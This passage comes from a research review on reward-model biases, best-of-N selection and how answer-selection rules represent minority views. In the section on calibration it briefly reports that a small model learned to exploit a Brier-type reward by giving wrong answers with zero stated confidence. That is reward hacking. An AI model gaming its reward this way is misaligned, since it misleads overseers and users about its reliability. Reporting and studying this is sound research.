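People of different races or genders could therefore get different answers to questions where race and gender are irrelevant. This harm differs from the loss of a minority viewpoint, because an answer tailored to a Black user might score highest for that user's prompt and still be worse advice. Demir and colleagues found signs of this after reinforcement learning. The reward model rated the model's answers as more helpful, but three language models used as judges detected more stereotypes, changes of tone and unrequested comments about identity. The experiment used one reward model and a small language model, and did not test best-of-N.

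A fixed bonus can still change which candidate wins if the candidates show different people. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examined reward models for generated images and found that race and gender helped predict an image's score, with differences that followed real-world demographic patterns rather than image quality. If the prompt asks for a picture of a doctor, the candidates can include people of different races and genders, so best-of-N would tend to discard images of some groups. The same could happen with text if the candidates were stories about different characters, but the study covered only images.

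### Which groups lose under every reward model

If reward models differ in whom they score lower, a developer could protect more views by using several of them, as in the earlier proposal to pick one at random for each answer. A Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model might differ in whether they favor answers that put family first or answers that put independence first, so picking between them at random would let each view win some of the time. The 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were also divided in how they scored texts that people had written in African American Language, and *The Dialect Tax* found penalties in both directions. The direction of these losses depends on the model or the topic, so they are poor evidence that selection always works against the same people.

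A mixture would not help where every reward model errs in the same direction. All 17 models were less accurate on the machine-translated dialect and favoured mainstream replies to it. Most of the best models on CARB did worst in Arabic. The strong agreement over income groups, parties and age groups in Elle's survey test may be another case, but that test did not establish whose answers would win. Developers would need different training data to address losses that all the models share, and CARB suggests that this can work.

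The evidence that a group consistently loses out is strongest for speakers of African American Language, because both the reward models and the language models made more mistakes when the prompt was in their dialect. The evidence is next strongest for Arabic speakers, although harder questions could explain some of the gap. For both groups, it mainly concerns reward models scoring good answers below worse ones. The evidence is weaker for minority opinions, because none of these studies counted how often each side of a disputed question won when both had competent answers.

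## Do reward models and judges penalise hedged answers?

An answer can hedge by admitting uncertainty about a fact, as in "I'm not sure, but I think the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott", or by declining to take a side on a question of value, as in "whether to live with your parents depends on the family". Researchers can look up the capital to check whether the doubt was justified, but they have no such check for the advice about parents, where "it depends" may be exactly what someone believes. There is strong evidence that scorers mark down admissions of uncertainty. There is much less about balanced answers, and some of that suggests people like them.

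### Admitting uncertainty about a fact

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident wording (such as "I'm 100% certain it's") scored 0.82, and uncertain wording (such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's") scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and uncertain wording means a rater would prefer the plain version 99.7 per cent of the time.

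The human raters behind that reward model had a much milder preference against hedging, which the model seems to have amplified. Uncertain wording appeared in 5.02 per cent of the texts they rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. Even this difference may overstate their dislike of hedging, because the rejected texts could have been worse in other ways.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, changed the wording while keeping the answer the same. They first set out how an ideal reward model r would rank four kinds of answer:

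$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

C stands for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and U for an added statement of uncertainty. A plain correct answer should score highest, because the reader can act on it without checking, and a plain incorrect answer lowest, because it contains no warning.

One study tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available and the fifth the older OpenAssistant model, on four sets of questions about general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Each answer began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the reward model usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the hedged wrong answer scored higher 2.4 to 37.6 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

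Hedging only the correct answer also reduced reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The fall was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model, which was barely better than chance to begin with, and 27.1 points for a Llama-based Skywork model that led a standard benchmark. On grade-school mathematics, the Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5 per cent of the time, so best-of-N would return the wrong answer in nearly three cases out of four if those were the only two candidates.

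Some language models also penalise hedging when they act as judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them on factual answers, with a reference answer to check against. Adding uncertain wording to correct answers cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.7 to 73.7 per cent and a small Llama model's from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly. Human judges were almost unaffected (87.3 per cent without hedges and 87.0 per cent with them), though only nine people took part. They were checking correctness, whereas the raters in Zhou and colleagues' data were choosing the answer they preferred, which may explain why only the raters seemed to mind hedging.

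In another test, a larger Llama model was given no reference answers and compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent of the time after the researchers added uncertain wording to them. This drop is partly reasonable, because a hedge makes an answer less useful to someone who takes the hedge seriously. People shown uncertain wording by Zhou and colleagues chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time.

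### Removing the bias from inside a reward model

A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and then turns the activations into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers without hedges. The result is a direction, p, along which hedged and plain answers tend to differ. They scaled p to length one and removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

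$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely. Suppose there were only two activations and the score was the first minus the second. A plain answer with activations of 2 and 0 would score 2, and its hedged version, with 2 and 3, would score −1. The two versions differ only in the second activation, so setting it to zero gives both a score of 2.

The correction reduced the real reward models' average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent, so the correction did little damage elsewhere.

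The correction did not fully produce the ideal ranking, however. On MMLU questions that the Llama-based Skywork model could answer, it had scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 99.7 per cent of the time, close to the ideal of 100. The correction reduced this to 65.4 per cent, and on questions the model got wrong, the figure fell from 98.6 to 33.7 per cent. The corrected model therefore tended to favour plain wording on questions it could answer and hedged wording on those it got wrong. This suggests that the reward model contained some information about its own reliability, which the bias against hedging had hidden.

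Removing too much can destroy that information. In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer. For a Qwen-based Skywork model, the correlation between favouring confidence and being able to answer rose from 0.182 to 0.386 when they removed the directions linked to confidence. For the Llama-based model, full removal cut the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, while removing half left it almost unchanged. A developer would have to tune the correction for each reward model. These tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show how the correction would affect advice about ageing parents.

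### Declining to take a side

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether language models that avoid taking sides when answering questions also avoid it when judging. They collected questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could respond to each question by agreeing, disagreeing or calling it debatable. The same models then judged pairs of short essays arguing opposite sides, and could declare a tie.

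All five were less neutral when judging pairs than when answering. For example, judges tended to side with "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, although the evidence is mixed. Where the researchers had data on how people answered, the more decisive judges matched the human split less well.

The contrast between answering and judging is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4o often took a side when answering if the prompt did not offer a neutral option. A judge that picks one of two essays may also be responding to the better argument, and the researchers found that judges scoring essays one at a time did attend to the quality of reasoning. More importantly for search, the judges often chose between two one-sided essays but never compared a one-sided essay with a balanced one, so the study does not show that a judge would reject a draft explaining both sides.

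Human ratings suggest that such a draft could do well. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The balanced answers gave each side one short paragraph. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average approval was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. One-sided answers averaged 0.74 or 0.75 among people who agreed with them, and 0.47 or 0.48 among people who did not. At these averages, a one-sided answer would score higher overall than the balanced one only if more than about 78 per cent of raters agreed with it.

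But the pairwise choices used to train most reward models don't measure how strongly a person prefers an answer. If everyone slightly preferred their own side's answer to the balanced one, a one-sided answer with 55 per cent support would beat the balanced answer by 55 to 45. The ranking of balanced answers could therefore depend on how developers collect and combine ratings, as it did for "depends" in the Borda calculation. Stray and colleagues showed each participant only one answer per issue, so we can't tell from their data which of two answers people would choose.

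The averages also hide some strong objections. Conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for the one that took their side. Some participants complained of false balance, including one who denied that school vouchers had two sides.

### Do hedges disappear from the final answers?

Researchers have shown that reward models give admissions of uncertainty lower scores, but not that best-of-N removes them from the answers users see. Fein and colleagues ran best-of-N with 64 candidates, but only to test a correction for length bias. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction for several biases, including a preference for confidence, and the correction adjusts to each new set of answers. Its best-of-N tests measured needless length and agreement with the user, not hedging. No published study seems to have used best-of-N to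 choose between balanced and one-sided answers.

Keeping only the highest-scoring answer could remove many factual hedges. Suppose a language model always gives the same answer but hedges it 80 per cent of the time. If the reward model always scores the plain version higher, a hedged answer wins only when every candidate is hedged. That happens 41 per cent of the time with four candidates and 3 per cent with 16. The user would then usually see a plain statement, even though the model expresses doubt on most runs.

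Real candidate answers differ in more than one phrase, though. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a trait that lowers the average score can still be common among the highest-scoring answers. Hedged answers might also be more careful or more accurate, which could offset the penalty.

The penalty may not apply to every kind of hedge. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) counted hedge words in pairs of answers and found that having more of them was barely correlated with a higher score from its original reward model (0.07). After further training on pairs in which the preferred answer tended to hedge more, the correlation rose to 0.26. Those preferred answers were also longer, so hedging may not have caused the whole change, but the result suggests that training data can make a reward model score hedges more highly.

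More direct evidence suggests that hedges disappear during training. Zhou and colleagues found that base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used uncertain wording more often than confident wording, while versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also found that such training made models state more confidence, and that the reward models used in it favoured high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. A user who sees few hedges may therefore be using a model that rarely writes them, whether or not a search picks among its answers.

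### When hedging is empty

Some hedges deserve a low score. If a chatbot adds "I'm not sure" to every answer, users can't tell which ones to check. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of hedging with a trivia game in which players won a point for relying on a correct AI answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking it up. When the AI hedged only wrong answers, players made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. When it also hedged some correct answers early in the game, the figure fell to 66 per cent in those rounds, then recovered to 98 per cent once the hedges became reliable. Early overconfidence did more lasting damage, and players made the right choice only 86 per cent of the time even after the AI had improved. Each version had only 25 players, but the results support both users who dislike needless hedging and those who want honest warnings.

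Vague answers are a different problem from hedged ones, because they can avoid being wrong without expressing doubt. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is vague but confident. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to mostly technical questions so that they made many general claims and few specific ones. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs, and chose the vague version much more often than people did. A search could therefore discard an answer that admits uncertainty and keep one with little information.

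Developers have begun to penalise empty hedging deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows more hedges in longer descriptions. Each hedge beyond the allowance cuts the reward by about 10 per cent, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61 per cent of its original value. The penalty discourages models from hedging every detail to avoid mistakes, but it counts phrases without checking whether the doubt is justified.

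*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a language model to judge political slant and a separate helpfulness score, which requires a genuine conclusion, to discourage noncommittal answers. If a family asks whether to share a home, an answer that explains when sharing works and when it doesn't might lose points for not choosing, even though it would help them decide.

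### Rewarding the right amount of doubt

For factual questions, a scorer should reward uncertainty that matches the chance of error. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a simple rule for when a model should decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when

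$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The paper suggests setting λ to 1 for homework help, which means the model should answer if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. For medical diagnosis, it suggests setting λ to 100, which means the model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent likely to be right.

Many useful hedges combine an answer with an estimate of its reliability. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, can be used to assess these. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, a stated confidence of 100 per cent gives an average score of 0.30, 50 per cent gives 0.25, and 70 per cent gives 0.21, the lowest possible.

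A model can exploit this rule by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it, which carries almost no penalty, so the scorer also has to reward correct answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that had learned to exploit one Brier-type reward by the end of training.

Developers can apply these rules to training questions whose answers they know, but during a search on a new question, the reward model has to estimate whether each candidate is right. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models can make this estimate to some extent once the bias against hedging is removed.

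On a question of value, a scorer can't check whether an answer's hedging matches its chance of being wrong, but it can check what the answer claims about disagreement. "People are divided" is accurate for Americans' views on sharing a home, but misleading for Georgians' nearly unanimous views on the duty to care for parents. Whether an answer is fair to each side needs a separate rating. In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), raters who had studied Wikipedia's definition of neutrality scored answers from 0 to 5. For three-quarters of the answers, their scores were within half a point of the average. That average included each rater's own score, which makes the agreement look closer than it was.

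A neutral answer isn't always right just because people disagree. Radharapu and colleagues point out that countries disagree about whether drinking alcohol should be legal, but developers in a particular country may still want a definite answer. A scorer that rewards balance therefore needs a rule for which questions should get a balanced answer, and people will disagree about that rule too.

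## Does preserving diversity improve the representation of people's views?

A search that keeps different answers improves representation only if its results come closer to people's views. Few experiments test this directly. Researchers have changed how a system selects among answers or how the model is trained, but many of them measure quality or variety without consulting the people concerned.

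### Predicting how people disagree

*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of best-of-N on human disagreement. The test used four collections of texts that several annotators had labelled, often differently. In one collection, four or six people rated how sarcastic a reply was from 1 to 6. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had to predict how the ratings would split, for instance that half the annotators would choose 2 and half would choose 5. This is a form of distributional pluralism, but the model describes the whole spread in a single answer, whereas under the usual definition, the spread should appear across many answers.

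The model made ten predictions for each text and explained each one in steps. A judge (Qwen3-32B again, in the main results) marked every step as great, okay or bad, and the system returned the prediction with the best average mark. Ruiz and colleagues changed only how the prediction was selected and did no training. For comparison, they averaged the ten predictions and calculated how well a perfect selector would do if it could see the real ratings. The table shows the average errors. An error of 1.00 for sarcasm means that the predicted ratings would have to move by one point on average to match the real ones.

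| Task | One prediction | Best-scored of ten | Average of ten | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Irony | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Logical inference | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Picking the highest-scoring prediction barely helped, while averaging the predictions reduced the error on every task. A programming mistake is unlikely to explain selection's poor result, because the same method raised the rate of correct answers by 14 and 18 per cent on two sets of mathematics problems. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the model's explanations were vaguer when it reasoned about people, which gave the judge less to assess. The models also wrote about ten times as much reasoning on hard competition problems as on these tasks.

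Averaging has a mathematical advantage on these measures, because the error of the average prediction can never exceed the average error of the individual predictions. Suppose one prediction is that 75 per cent of Americans consider sharing a home with ageing parents a good idea, and another is that 35 per cent do. The survey figure is 55, so each prediction is off by 20 points, but their average is exactly right. If the predictions were 75 and 85, their average would be off by 25 points, the same as the average of their errors. Averaging therefore helps only when some predictions are too high and others too low.

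The data fit this explanation. On the fifth of paraphrase questions where the ten predictions differed most, averaging achieved 46 per cent of the perfect selector's improvement, compared with 9 per cent on the fifth where they differed least. Variety among the candidates helped, but only when the system combined them. The perfect selector's low errors are less encouraging than they look, because it uses the right answer to choose among ten guesses, and one of them will be fairly close. The result also may not carry over to advice about families, because judgments of sarcasm are not moral or political views.

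Two newer studies used opinion surveys. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), a model read a description of a person and picked one answer to each of 964 survey questions. Its answers often clustered on one option, and they matched the real groups' answers less closely than when the model gave a percentage for every option. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4o could describe a distribution but not sample from it.

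*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by estimating a population's answers from those of its groups. For a given country and question, the system chooses relevant traits, such as age and religion, and combines them into groups. It writes several perspectives for each group, predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and averages the predictions within groups and then across them. The method doesn't need training on survey answers, and it doesn't discard perspectives for scoring low.

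The researchers tested the method on 28,763 combinations of country and question, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the predicted and real splits are identical. Across four language models, the method's average distance was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the model answered for the country as a whole. The method also did 13 to 25 per cent better than Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines several models, each trained on text from a different community. Asking the models to consider multiple viewpoints before answering made three of the four less accurate than asking them directly. The method's structure and averaging evidently mattered more than a general instruction to think broadly.

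Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population (0.276 against 0.284 with the largest model), but this is not evidence that overrepresenting small groups makes a prediction fairer. Wu and colleagues found that the predictions were less accurate for groups with larger weights, which would explain the difference. The weights were also rough, because the researchers multiplied separate national figures for each trait as if traits such as age and religion were unrelated. A rival method that trained on real survey answers did much better with one of the four models (0.217 against 0.292) but worse with the other three.

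### Whether moral questions need varied answers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, reached a conclusion that seems to count against preserving diversity. They trained two small models on moral dilemmas with several kinds of reinforcement learning. One method, DAPO, maximises reward by pushing the model towards the highest-scoring answers. Another, FlowRL, aims to give each answer a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is its score, so that other good answers remain available.

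Experts listed criteria for each dilemma, such as considering everyone affected or giving advice that someone could act on. An answer's score was the weighted share of good criteria it met, minus the weighted share of faults it contained. The Qwen model scored 0.37 before training, 0.60 after FlowRL and 0.67 after DAPO. Llama scored 0.61 after FlowRL and 0.69 after DAPO. Like DAPO, PPO and GRPO maximise reward, but FlowRL outscored them with both models. The researchers also plotted 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions. Answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas mostly formed one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that alignment does not necessarily need methods that preserve diversity.

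This conclusion doesn't cover whose views are kept. The score rates answers one at a time, and even the version that used eight answers per question averaged their scores. Suppose one answer recommends sharing a home with ageing parents, another recommends against it, and both weigh the parents' wishes, the cost and the carer's job equally well. A model that always gives the first answer will get the same average as one that gives each half the time, so the score can't show that the first model leaves out the view of the 24 per cent of Americans who call the arrangement a bad idea.

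When two answers score differently, a model that varies its answers does worse on this measure. If they score 0.70 and 0.60, a model that maximises reward perfectly always gives the first and averages 0.70. A model that matches FlowRL's target with β at 10 gives the first answer 73 per cent of the time and averages 0.67. Its average is lower because it sometimes gives the second answer, as it was designed to do.

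It is also unclear whether FlowRL made the answers more varied. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. The paper prints two answers from each of three training methods, including FlowRL. All six recommend an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. If FlowRL's answers were this similar throughout, the experiment compared two uniform models, and we can learn little from it about the value of a varied one.

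The cluster plots are weak evidence too. They use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and does not reliably preserve distances, so a cluster that looks tight in the plot may be looser in the original data. The plots also rely on embeddings, which can place opposite recommendations close together.

The researchers defined diversity as finding varied high-scoring answers, and noted that diversity "with respect to minorities" is a different sense of the word. The ICML 2026 version, retitled *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, reaches a more careful and much more defensible conclusion. Its abstract states that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment", and that the need for diversity-preserving training depends on how the evaluator distributes rewards. A single type of answer can do very well under criteria that reward considering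 everyone affected, but different criteria could favour a wider range.

### Rewarding coverage of views

A model can also be trained to include varied views in each answer. Fu and colleagues did this with the small model, raising its coverage of reference views from 27.2 with prompting to 46.7. Modular Pluralism, in which a larger model merges the community models' answers into one, averaged 39.2, as did OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.4 when the prompt asked for many perspectives.

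These figures come from questions like those in the training data, with similar reference views. The researchers also tested the models on the questions from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The same small model's score rose only from 0.326 to 0.359, a 10 per cent gain compared with 72 per cent on the original test. A model with 8 billion parameters improved more, from 0.337 to 0.428, and overtook Modular Pluralism (0.389), but GPT-5.4 still scored slightly higher, at 0.441. Training for coverage therefore seems to help beyond the training data, though by much less than the main result suggests.

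Automatic scoring can easily go wrong, as the details of the reward show. The program uses embeddings to match each perspective in an answer to a reference view. At first, several perspectives could match the same view, so the researchers required one-to-one matches. Training without that rule reduced coverage on questions with five reference views from 54.6 to 39.4. They also added a reward for perspectives that differ from one another, because without it answers kept getting longer, which produced more matches. But when difference counted as much as coverage, coverage fell to 43.7, while the share of distinct perspectives rose only from 97.7 to 99.0 per cent.

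Rewarding difference alone would thus have been a mistake. Rewarding coverage works only as well as the list of views allows, because the model gets no reward for expressing a view missing from the list, however many people hold it. Fu and colleagues warn that their list may favour the values of majority groups.

### Searching for a statement everyone can accept

A search can also aim to satisfy the person who likes the result least. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tried this for groups that have to agree on a short statement. For each participant, they gave a language model that person's written opinion and used the model as a stand-in. The stand-in rates a draft by how probable it finds each token, and the draft's overall score is the lowest rating from any participant:

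$$\text{score}(X) = \min_i \sum_t \log \pi_i(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here π_i is the stand-in for participant i and x_t is the token at position t. If one draft has scores of −10, −12 and −40 from three participants' stand-ins, and another has −20, −22 and −25, this search keeps the second because its minimum is higher, even though the first has the higher total. Beam search with this score discards any draft that becomes too unlikely under even one participant's stand-in.

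In the main experiment, which covered three topics, beam search with a width of four did best. Blair and Larson measured how surprising the final statement was to the stand-in for the least satisfied participant, so lower scores are better. Beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for best-of-four with the same aim and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine, which drafts whole statements and then holds a simulated vote. Beam search had an advantage in this comparison because it could check the participants' ratings at every token, while best-of-four could only choose among four finished statements.

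A second experiment in the appendix reversed the result. It used five topics and a different language model, Google's Gemma 2, and let best-of-N draw more candidates. The three measures, for which lower is better, were surprise according to Gemma, surprise according to Llama, and the worst rank GPT-4.1 gave the statement when judging for each participant in turn.

| Method | Surprise (Gemma) | Surprise (Llama) | Worst rank |
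|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Best-of-50 came first on every measure, though its lead over beam search was tiny when Gemma, the model that had guided the search, also did the scoring. Widening the beam from four to eight made the statements worse on all three measures. Blair and Larson think the search was probably discarding drafts because of misleading early scores, as also happens in mathematics. With enough candidates and a score that protects the least satisfied participant, best-of-N did better than the more elaborate beam search, even though it is often criticized in arguments about minority views.

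No participant rated these statements, but Blair and Larson checked the stand-ins against 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements each. The stand-ins' ratings agreed better with a person's own ratings when they were given more of that person's text, but the correlation was still fairly low when they were given all of it. Language models are also unreliable judges of representativeness. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of AI systems that deliberate on people's behalf, found that win rates under a GPT judge varied considerably depending on which model had written each statement. The study switched to two independent judges and had one model write every statement.

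Consensus and pluralism are also different goals. A statement such as "families should decide together" might satisfy every participant slightly while leaving out everything they disagree about, whereas an Overton-pluralistic answer would describe the disagreement.

Blair and Larson's other proposal, a lottery over statements, comes closer to distributional pluralism. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of the participants' expected benefits. Suppose 100 people are divided as in the 2022 survey and each values only their own answer. The lottery then returns "good idea" 55 per cent of the time, "bad idea" 24 per cent and "depends" 21 per cent, matching the survey. A rule that maximised total benefit would return "good idea" every time. Blair and Larson prove that no group could do better for its members by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it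 to other statements. They tested the lottery only on an artificial tree with 81 possible texts. There are too many possible real statements for the system to consider them all, so it has to use a restricted set, and the guarantee covers only the statements in that set.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares rules for selecting among opinions that participants wrote themselves, using participants' votes. The rules favour popularity, agreement across political groups, variety or proportional representation. One measure is the share of people who approve of none of the selected opinions, which comes close to showing whether a minority's views have been left out.

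No rule was best on every measure. The best compromise between representation and variety came from a rule that first enforces proportional representation and then avoids near-duplicates. It protects a group that agrees on an opinion if the group is large enough. The 24 per cent who say "bad idea" would be protected with five places, where the minimum is 20 per cent of participants, but not with four, where it is 25 per cent. Each participant votes on only a few opinions and the platform estimates the rest, but these votes are still better evidence about representation than a language model's opinion of what people would accept.

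### When the candidates hardly differ

Changing the selection rule does little if the candidates are nearly the same. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) drew up to 64 answers to each prompt, grouped them by meaning using embeddings, and returned the most typical answer from the largest group. This method raised accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from 59 to 67.5 per cent, but on open-ended requests it improved quality by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale for any of the three small models.

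A median of 97 per cent of the main model's answers to an open-ended request fell into one group, compared with 38 per cent for its base version. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed mainly in which factors they listed. Raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often, made the answers more varied but lowered their quality by 0.81 points, far more than voting could recover.

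The study measured quality, not representation. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that answers with the same template but different substance can land in one group, so the grouping may overstate how similar the answers were. They also warn that where reasonable people differ, their method "systematically discards the minority view" without telling the user. In their experiment, it had few minority answers left to discard. It could do more harm if combined with a method that produced more varied candidates.

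*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that switches between the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B as it writes. Ten answers from the base model had about 8.1 distinct meanings and an average reward of 1.28, while ten from the chat model had 2.6 meanings and a reward of 7.62. The best version of the system uses the chat model for punctuation and formatting, and otherwise uses the base model wherever that model is unsure how to continue. This changes how the system writes candidate answers, without any retraining or search.

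The mixture did 21.3 per cent better than the strongest alternative on a combined measure of variety and quality. Diverse beam search, one of the alternatives, almost never offered the best trade-off between the two. Four human raters found the mixture's answers more varied than the chat model's in 79 per cent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64 per cent on another. They also rated the mixture's answers higher in quality. Switching at random mostly varied the wording and added little variety in meaning.

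A base model has not yet learned raters' preferences, so bringing it back could plausibly recover views that later training made rare, but it could also recover errors that training had removed. The prompts covered general requests, conversation and stories, and nobody labelled the opinions in the answers. Readers can also miss variety that a metric detects. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that giving a model fuller descriptions of imaginary people slightly increased the distance between its answers' embeddings, but human raters noticed no wider range of viewpoints.

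### The comparison still missing

The studies differ in what they changed, what they measured and who or what did the judging.

| Study | What changed | What the study measured | Basis of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and colleagues | Selection | Distributional pluralism | Real annotations |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompting and averaging | Distributional pluralism | Real survey answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training | Quality of moral reasoning | A small judge model |
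| Fu and colleagues | Training | Overton pluralism | Language models and machine-written views |
| Blair and Larson | Search | Acceptability to the least satisfied participant | Models standing in for participants |
| Hafid and colleagues | Selection of human-written opinions | Representation of participants | Participants' votes, some of them predicted |
| Ahmed and Elafifi | Selection | Answer quality | A language model, checked by two people |
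| Wang and colleagues | Word-by-word writing | Variety and quality | Automatic measures and four raters |

For distributional pluralism, the evidence favours averaging several predictions rather than choosing one. But essays cannot be averaged as percentages can, so a system that gives advice would still have to draw one position at random. For Overton pluralism, training a model to cover more views raises its automatic scores, but it is unknown whether people feel better represented. None of these experiments tested steerable pluralism.

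Nobody seems to have compared selection rules on the same candidate answers and asked people with known views to judge the results. Such a study could take questions with good survey data and have one model write two sets of 64 answers to each. The model would write the answers in the first set independently and would be asked for different values in the second, since asking for variety has produced more minority answers in earlier work. The researchers would then apply ordinary best-of-N, soft best-of-N, a rule that reserves a place for each view, and a random draw to each set. Because every rule would choose from the same candidates, any difference between their results would come from selection.

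Each kind of pluralism would need its own measurement. For distributional pluralism, the researchers would repeat the whole process and count how often it returns each view. Detecting a fall in the share of "bad idea" answers from 24 to 12 per cent would take about 160 runs under each rule, by the usual statistical standards. For Overton pluralism, people who hold each view would rate how well a single answer represents them. For steerable pluralism, the same people would ask for advice written from their own viewpoint and judge whether the answer reflects that viewpoint.

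The answers would have to be about equally long, and every rule would have to show the same number of them. Otherwise a rule that shows three essays would probably satisfy more people than a rule that shows one, even if it chose the three at random.

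## What a fair selection rule would owe to minorities

Even if researchers ran that comparison and learned exactly whom each selection rule serves, they would still have to decide which result is fair, and people who accept the same measurements can disagree about that.

### Three answers for 100 people

Suppose 100 people ask the same question and the system can choose among three answers. Answer A gives 60 of them 1 unit of benefit each and the other 40 nothing. Answer B gives those 40 people 3 units each and the other 60 nothing. Answer C gives everyone 0.8 units. If people vote for the answer that helps them most, A wins by 60 to 40. B has the highest average benefit. C is best for whoever gains least, because A and B each leave some people with nothing.

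The system could also avoid a fixed winner. It could pick one person at random and return that person's favourite, which would be A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, or it could show A and B side by side.

| Rule | Answer returned | Average benefit | Benefit to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | 0.60 | 0 |
| Highest average | B | 1.20 | 0 |
| Protect whoever gains least | C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
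| Random draw by support | A 60%, B 40% | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Slate of two | A and B | 1.80 | 1.00 |

The slate looks best, but its figures depend on all readers recognising the answer that suits them and losing nothing by reading the other one. The random draw never returns C, because nobody likes it best.

Protecting the worst-off is different from protecting minorities, because under B the majority gets nothing. Someone who thinks the 40 deserve to win because they have more at stake is arguing for maximizing average benefit, and has to accept that the 40 would lose if A were worth 3 units to each of the 60.

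### What comparisons reveal about intensity

A developer who wanted the highest average benefit could not know to choose B, because raters report which answer they prefer but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the average that a method delivers. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. In the example, returning A gives a ratio of 2 and returning C gives a ratio of 1.5.

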